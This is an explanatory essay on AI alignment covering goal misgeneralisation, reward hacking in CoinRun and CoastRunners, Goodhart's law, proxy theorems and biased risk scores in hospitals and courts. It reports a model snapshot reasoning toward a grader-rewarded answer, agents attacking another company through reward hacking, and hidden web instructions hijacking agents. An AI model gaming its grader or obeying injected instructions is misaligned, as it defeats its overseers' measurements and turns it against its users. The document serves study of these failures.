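# Why AI alignment matters: what misaligned systems have done, what they might do, and how the harm is assessed

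## What it means for an AI system to be misaligned

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. A system is aligned to the degree that it does this, and misaligned when it pursues something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a test at OpenAI. A model received a request for a random odd number, alongside a stray block of data indicating that an automatic grader would reward even numbers. The model, which was a snapshot from late in a training run and not a released product, returned 4.

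Weak arithmetic doesn't explain this, because the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, reached the conclusion that it should output an even number. But a chain of thought may not reflect everything that drives a model, so Højmark and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained two copies of one model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often each copy wrote in the style that its own documents linked to the grader. That gap tended to widen during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for a score. The model snapshots had received no safety training, so the result is a poor guide to how often a finished product would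 do the same.

Researchers disagree about how to define misalignment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define it as having goals that are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith defines it as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives, meaning the quantities or goals that people build or train it to achieve. Some experts doubt that AI systems have goals at all. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one respondent traced the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Another would speak of a goal whenever a system acts outside human intention and causes harm, however the behaviour arose. That looser usage is enough for most purposes, because one can establish that a program steers towards even numbers, for example, without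 settling whether it wants anything.

### Inability, misuse and faulty deployment

A bad result alone proves little about whether a system is aligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can miscount the objects in a picture. A model that does this has the right goal but fails to achieve it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls failures without misalignment "pure malfunction" and treats them as a risk that would remain even if alignment were solved.

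Misuse starts with a person who has a harmful purpose. For example, a hacker might get a model to help attack critical infrastructure, against the developer's wishes. The model may be doing exactly what its user intends, so better alignment doesn't obviously help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think other techniques could in principle avoid this trade-off.

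Faulty deployment means putting a system to work without the information, limits or supervision that the job requires. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a hypothetical agent running a power grid. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person approving each step. The agent in the example does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. They call this a mistake. If the operator never connected the agent to the maintenance records, the operator is largely responsible for it.

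They classify harmful behaviour by where the reason for the harm lies. They count the behaviour as misaligned if the reason is present in the system or its training, because the system could then in principle have predicted it, but not if the reason lies in surroundings the system had no access to. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user who hasn't mentioned being at a funeral is not misaligned on this test. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, even though nothing in it resembles a plan.

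Real incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to doing so, can be hard to classify as misalignment, inability or bad use. In one, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for relevant cases and submitted invented ones to a court. *The AI Alignment Problem*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera, lists this under reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. That may be part of the explanation, if training favoured answers that merely looked right. But the model also failed to find real cases, which is inability, and the lawyer took an unreliable tool's output to court, which is bad use. Attacks can be hard to classify too. Bengio and colleagues explain that hidden instructions on a website can hijack an agent and turn it against its own user, in which case the harm comes from both an outsider's bad purpose and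 a weakness in the system.

### Where a system's objective comes from

Sometimes designers write the objective by hand. The usual form is an objective function, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes as a mathematical expression whose value is large when a model performs badly and small when it performs well. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this value. In reinforcement learning, designers instead supply a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour during training, and the system learns to increase its score.

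For a few tasks, it is easy to write down what the designer wants. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of backgammon, where the reward is zero for every position before the end of the game, then a number between −192 and +192 depending on the result. Carrying a mug across a room is harder. Rudner and Toner use this task to separate what the designer wants (the mug moved in good time, with nothing broken), what the designer writes down (a bonus for keeping clear of other objects, penalties for slowness and for the wrong location) and what the robot ends up doing. The written version is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as clicks are for satisfaction. Proxies leave out some of what people want. Caldwell and colleagues mention a robot that learned to move a table when its designers wanted it to move a block to a target position on that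 table.

Other objectives come from data. Amazon trained a tool to rate résumés from one to five stars, using the résumés of people it had already hired. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the data could only show which candidates resembled earlier hires, and the model learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Language models also learn from data. They are first trained to predict the next word of a text, which is a powerful but imperfect proxy for giving a sensible response.

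Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer what people want from their behaviour. However, Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that many different reward functions fit any observed behaviour. Choosing among them requires controversial assumptions about how rational people are.

People can judge results even when nobody can write a rule for producing them. In an experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, human labellers compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of these choices, the robot had learned to do a backflip. Chatbot developers apply the same idea to text by training a reward model on human judgements, then using it to score the language model's answers during further training. A chatbot may go through all of this training in stages,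 ending with a round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it is trained toward several objectives rather than one.

### The coin at the end of the level

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its objective is well written. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else, which matched what the designers wanted. In every training level, however, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

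This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one elsewhere. "Get the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward as long as the coin is on the right, and running right appears to be easier to learn. The two kinds of failure differ in score, because a system that exploits a badly specified objective scores well on it, whereas the coin program scored badly on a correct objective.

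In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a program with the same kind of training still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50%. A character running to the right will often bump into a coin by accident, and the small advantage over the baseline may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Even "run right" is an inference, because the program might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels where the character could pass through that wall, and the character kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. But the component that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. So instead of the coin, the program had two different wrong targets, one in how it moved and another in how it estimated reward.

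The same paper gives a formal test for distinguishing a failure of goals from a failure of ability. The test calculates how probable a program's path in a new setting would be for something pursuing a goal, averaged over the goals it might have, and compares this with how probable the path would be for a "device", a policy that need not be pursuing anything. If the reward is low but the path is more probable for the goal-seeker, the program has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path leading to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 to the path of a program that simply got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings, so with real systems investigators mostly have to argue from behaviour.

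The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. But this kind of fix requires designers to know which coincidence to remove from the training levels, and here they knew because they had created it themselves.

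Langosco and colleagues also used a game that rewarded a program only for opening chests, each of which required a key. The program trained on levels where keys were scarce. When it was moved to levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys are a simplified version of an instrumental goal, which is something a system seeks because it helps with many other goals. Other examples are access, resources and staying switched on.

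The same system can also have both a flawed objective and a misgeneralised goal, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. The model that answered 4 resembles the coin program. Højmark and colleagues make this comparison, likening the grader to the right-hand end of the level.

### Instructions, intentions and interests

The phrase "what people want," treated so far as one thing, can refer to their instructions, their intentions or their interests. Suppose a woman tells an agent with access to her email and bank account, "Make the emails from my bank stop." Closing the account would carry out her instruction, but she only intends for the agent to hide the overdraft warnings she is sick of. It would be in her interest, however, to read every warning, because the charges are mounting.

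Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, finds problems with each of these targets. Few researchers want machines that follow instructions completely literally. Intentions are a better target, but understanding them may require a full model of human language and institutions, and people can intend things that are misinformed or cruel. Preferences inferred from behaviour are no safer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. People with few opportunities also learn to want less. Serving people's interests would guard against self-harm, but somebody must decide whose interests count, and stealing may be in a person's interest even if they have no right to do it. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

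Intention is the most workable standard for judging a particular failure, because developers and users can usually say what they meant. But applying it requires specifying whose intention the system failed, since a developer and a user may want different things. A system can also be fully aligned by this standard and still do harm if its designers are malicious or, as Rudner and Toner add, merely indifferent.

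### Wiener's warning, and what to ask of a case

Value specification is the task of stating or teaching what people want so that a machine can pursue it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that anyone using a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better make sure that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples, quoted in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, is a machine for war games. If its rules for victory don't match what a country wants, it may win on points at the cost of national survival.

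Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, quotes Wiener's warning and responds by proposing machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more capable than people. *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the American author Brian Christian, follows the researchers who encountered these failures in working systems.

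General arguments like these are easy to illustrate but hard to test, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case. What did the people responsible intend, and what did they reward? What harm followed, and how was it measured? How much of that harm came from the objective, rather than from misuse, careless deployment or the system's lack of ability?

The bias in Amazon's résumé tool is well established, but it is unclear how much harm it did. Amazon intended the tool to find strong candidates but rewarded it for favoring applicants who resembled past hires, which explains why it rated women's résumés lower. Its engineers discovered the lower ratings after several months of work on the project. Rudner and Toner note that it is unclear to what extent Amazon used the tool in practice, so we don't know whether the bias kept anyone from being hired.

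## The boat that scored points instead of finishing the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play it, and the program learned to collect points in a lagoon instead of finishing the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim of the game is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and they earn none directly for moving further along it. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

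The program found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It steered in a large circle, timing each turn to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent higher, on average, than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

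This is a clearer case of misalignment than Amazon's résumé tool. OpenAI wanted the program to finish the race but rewarded it for scoring points. The program was capable, since timing the turns takes skill, and nobody was misusing it, so the failure came from the objective. It did no harm outside the game.

### Why training reinforced the loop

In reinforcement learning, a program typically starts by acting more or less at random. Now and then the boat hits a target and the score goes up. The training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actions that led to those points more likely in similar positions.

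A boat that wanders into the lagoon hits several targets close together. If it keeps turning, it can hit them again when they reappear, and the extra points make it more likely to repeat the turn. If it comes back too early, it finds no targets, so training also improves the timing of the circle. As the boat spends more time in the lagoon, the program gets less experience of the rest of the course and has fewer chances to discover anything better. Fires and collisions affect this process only if they lose the boat points or time, and evidently those losses were too small to stop the circling.

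The boat can score more by circling than by racing because it earns points for hitting targets, not for finishing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boat that races normally hits 40 targets in two minutes, while a boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every 7.5 seconds. In two minutes, the second boat completes 16 circles and hits 48 targets, which is 20 percent more.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and a system earns it while playing within the rules. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the system bypass the challenge. CoastRunners fits mostly in the first category, because the rules allow the boat to hit targets that have reappeared. The usual remedy for a flawed reward is to change what earns points, although stopping the targets from reappearing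 would also have ended the loop.

Clark and Amodei suggested letting the program imitate human players, almost all of whom try to finish the race. They also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. Their third idea was to train a program on many racing games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. They noted that a program trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat driving off the road as unimportant even where the stakes were higher.

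### Goodhart's law

OpenAI's assumption was reasonable for ordinary play. A boat has to travel along the route to reach most of the targets, so human players who score high probably also race well. The assumption failed when OpenAI trained a system to maximize the score.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

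Optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is an imperfect guide to skill, so some of the tallest candidates will disappoint. The paper also describes a more abrupt failure, extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. The boat fits this description, since circling a lagoon is very different from the racing that made the score look like a good measure.

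Whether more optimisation makes things worse depends on how common large errors in the measure are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error, so an option can score highly because it is good or because its error is large. If errors follow a bell curve, huge errors are very rare, and the correlation between measure and goal weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are more common than equally extreme values of the goal, the highest-scoring options mostly owe their scores to error, and even stricter selection can do harm.

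They estimate that, in the dangerous case, a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 justifies narrowing the options to roughly the top half, but no further. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that the error was unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the measure vanishes, a case they call benign. In another case, which they constructed with a heavy-tailed error, the goal falls towards its minimum.

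In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the effect in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge. They drew a true reward at random, mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They represent every possible way of behaving as a point in a solid with flat faces, where the proxy and the true reward each increase in some direction. Moving in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward at first, as long as the angle between the two directions is less than a right angle. But when the path reaches a face, it has to turn and run along the surface, and the new direction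 can reduce the true reward while the proxy keeps rising. They also derived a rule for stopping the optimisation early that provably avoids this fall.

### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of the things people value. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to push the proxy towards its maximum.

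In a constructed example with two attributes, a and b, the true value is ln(a) + ln(b). The logarithms represent diminishing returns, so going from 1 to 2 adds as much value as going from 5 to 10. The budget is a + b ≤ 10, and the proxy is a alone. The world starts at a = 2 and b = 5, which leaves three units of the budget unspent. Suppose the machine spends those first.

| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
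|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Until a reaches 5, the machine draws on the unspent budget and people benefit. After that, every extra unit of a takes a unit away from b. People are still better off at a = 8 than at the start, but worse off once a passes about 8.9. As b approaches zero, the true value falls without limit, even though the proxy keeps rising.

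Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee a loss like this. First, for any level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, if the machine changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worth less than u. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough, where how low depends on u. When both conditions hold, a machine that fully maximises the proxy leaves people with value u or less, however low u is and whichever route the machine takes. The theorem applies to every continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes.

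Changing the example shows why the conditions matter. If a law kept b from falling below 2, the machine would stop at a = 8 with a true value of 2.77, still better than the starting point. If the true value were a + b, trading one for the other would leave the total unchanged, and it would still be 10 after the machine had spent the budget. Diminishing returns make the trade harmful. In the general model, the first condition holds if the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as each attribute grows and some technical requirements are met.

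One proposed remedy is a machine that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. In the example, it would raise *a* to 5 and stop, which happens to be the best possible outcome. But the machine would have to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

Another remedy is for a person to check the machine at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the machine off. This alone doesn't guarantee a benefit, because the machine could destroy a great deal of b between checks for a tiny gain in a. To guarantee an improvement, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. They also assume that the person knows which attributes currently matter most per unit of resource, and that the machine doesn't hinder changes to its proxy. In the example, the person would ask for more a at the start and switch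 to b once a passed 5. Combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state, but only if the assumptions of both hold.

### Rewarding a step along the way

The targets in CoastRunners are a different kind of proxy, because hitting them is normally a step towards racing well. A designer can avoid rewarding such steps in chess, as in backgammon, because a player protects the queen only to win, as Van Roy explains in *Reward Learning* (2025). In harder tasks, an untrained program might almost never reach the final goal, so designers often reward progress to speed up learning.

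*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out in an example with three states: a waiting state worth 0, a waypoint worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. At each step, a machine trying to leave the waiting state has only a small probability ε of reaching the waypoint. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the waiting state.

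With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a machine that always moves on needs about 102 steps per cycle and earns 99, an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer wrongly gives the waypoint a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under this proxy, moving on earns an average of 1.03 per step, while staying at the waypoint earns 5. A machine that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

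Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, produces the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a waypoint reward below about 0.99 would do no damage, so a slight error is dangerous only in some environments. The researchers identify two features that make an environment dangerous in this way: the system cannot visit the highly rewarded states often, and it can stay in poorly rewarded states that lead to them.

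Researchers knew about this problem long before CoastRunners. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving. A year later, Ng and colleagues showed how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, the system gains reward for moving closer to the goal and loses it again for moving away, so circling earns nothing overall.

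Learning the reward from people, as Clark and Amodei suggested, can recreate the problem. A person comparing two clips of a game may prefer the one where the player seems closer to success. A common method of reward learning assumes that such choices reflect only what happened in the clips, so it can treat a promising position as valuable in itself. Marklund and colleagues point to a program that learned the game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward of this kind. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the program stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

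The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers think their definition of the confusion is probably too restrictive to fit real settings exactly.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

A designer might hope to find a proxy that no system can game. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

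For example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a worse job never scores higher than a better one. But if the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Leaving something out of the reward can therefore be harmless, depending on how much the omitted things matter together.

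For the full range of policies, including those that choose actions at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The reason is again geometric. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and a system that can choose any policy can make that change. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

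If a system can choose only from a finite set of policies, for instance because it never acts at random, there is always a useful proxy that is safe but not identical to the true reward. However, the proof builds this proxy from the true reward, which designers usually can't write down.

The definition is also so strict that it counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy and the true reward disagree only about behaviour that training would never discover. The paper's example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would be a wonderful result but would score poorly on dishwashing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* therefore warns that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". This fits the results of Karwowski and colleagues, who saw the true reward fall in about a fifth of their experiments.

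### From a game to deployed systems

The boat example shows that a capable program can score well on a plausible measure while failing at the task. It can't show how often this happens, and neither can the experiments with many environments. Alexander Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of nine settings, but they had built the proxies themselves to study it. Similarly, the 19.3 percent figure depends on which worlds and rewards Karwowski and colleagues chose to sample.

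There is reason to think that the problem persists as systems become more capable. Pan and colleagues, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. A decade after CoastRunners, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) used the boat to illustrate the reward hacking that led OpenAI's agents to attack another company. But some of the measured patterns may not hold for stronger systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, advises caution in extrapolating from its results because its models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy.

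The mathematical models' conclusions hold only under certain conditions. Applying Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to a real product would require evidence that the proxy competes for resources with something it omits, and that the omitted thing can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The theorem also assumes that the machine pursues a fixed proxy as far as possible. It doesn't show when the losses begin, and a company that revises its proxy in time may avoid them.

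Whether a company does so depends on whether it notices the problem. Anyone watching CoastRunners could see a burning boat going in circles. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content, where advertising revenue is easy to measure and a community's well-being is extremely hard. Designers who leave well-being out of the proxy for that reason will also have trouble seeing it decline.

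## Risk scores in courts and hospitals, and Brian Christian's argument

CoastRunners harmed nobody, but hospitals and courts rely on similar stand-ins when they use software to score people. In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), Brian Christian argues that specifying values is already a problem in ordinary systems, and that their failures are of the same kind as those people fear from advanced AI. When he began working on the book full-time in 2016, two groups were raising alarms separately. One worried about machines far more capable than people, the subject of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The other worried about the ethics of present-day data use, as Cathy O'Neil did in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), Christian described the two groups' work as "part of the same project", because a six-parameter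 formula that recommends parole and a language model with 100 billion parameters should both do what people want. About half the people he talked to disagreed that the two groups shared a project.

The book has three parts. The first is about prediction and includes the court and hospital systems described below. The second is about agency and covers reinforcement learning and rewards that go wrong, such as the one for the circling bicycle. In another example, simulated creatures became so good at hiding in trees from predators that they never left and starved. The third is about normativity, and covers how machines could learn what people want by imitating them, inferring their goals or staying uncertain about them. Christian illustrates the difficulty with a driver who reaches for a drink and knocks the autopilot's off-switch with an elbow, an instruction the car would probably be right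 to ignore.

The first part provides the main evidence for the thesis, because its systems were built to guide real decisions about people.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex health needs. This is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the tool's inputs, scores and objective, as well as records of what later happened to the patients.

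Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

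At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. But the tool predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541, and care for white patients $34,059.

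The bias arose because patients don't always receive the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that mistrust and doctors' biases reduce the care Black patients receive. A tool that accurately predicts spending will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

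The paper's most prominent estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their target, and this second experiment is a better guide to what a corrected tool could achieve.

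| What the model predicted | Black share of highest-risk patients | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants to save money.

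The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Making the tool predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the manufacturer had tested this change but not yet built it into its product.

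Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The study measured who missed out on extra help, but not how much their health suffered as a result.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one system learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so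 well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

The researchers needed to know how likely a patient was to die without being admitted, but the records showed only how often patients died after the treatment they received. Using the model to decide admissions could have led hospitals to withhold the care that made asthma patients appear safe. Testing the model on more records of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the danger, because those records contain the same pattern.

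The most accurate models were neural networks, which had almost certainly learned the pattern too, but nobody could see how they reached their predictions. The researchers knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers instead used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a visible weight, so a person can change the weight for asthma by hand.

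Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with. It also linked asthma to lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

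### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, bases the scores on 137 questions but does not publish its calculations, according to *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. Courts can use such scores when deciding on bail, parole or sentences.

ProPublica obtained the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with the defendants' arrests over the next two years. The reporters counted a new arrest as reoffending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets, and treated any score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk.

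| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica used the first two rows to argue that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race, which is the kind of comparison in the third row.

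Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both patterns. She also checked whether other differences between the defendants explained the gap in false positives. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

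ProPublica made a mistake in building its two-year dataset. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that the mistake raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. It also affects the third row of the table but makes little difference to the first two.

### Why a score can't meet both standards

Chouldechova showed that the two standards conflict whenever the groups have different rates of rearrest. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, and let FPR, FNR and PPV stand for the three measures in the table. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

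FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this example, a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people are rearrested. The tool correctly flags 325 of them and, with a PPV of 0.6, mistakenly flags about 217 others, or 43 percent of the 500 who are not rearrested. In the second group, 400 people are rearrested. The tool correctly flags 260 of them and mistakenly flags about 173 others, or only 29 percent of the 600 who are not rearrested.

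A flag can be equally reliable in two groups even when someone who won't be rearrested is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other. In Chouldechova's data, the rearrest rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a tool that met Northpointe's standard of equal reliability had to have unequal error rates.

Designers can choose which inequality to accept. If they kept the PPV equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, the tool would miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who are rearrested. They could instead let the PPV differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better option in some cases, although a high-risk rating would then imply a different likelihood of rearrest for Black and white defendants.

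Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions. First, the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 are rearrested. Second, people who are rearrested have the same average score, x, in both groups. Third, people who are not rearrested have the same average score, y, in both groups.

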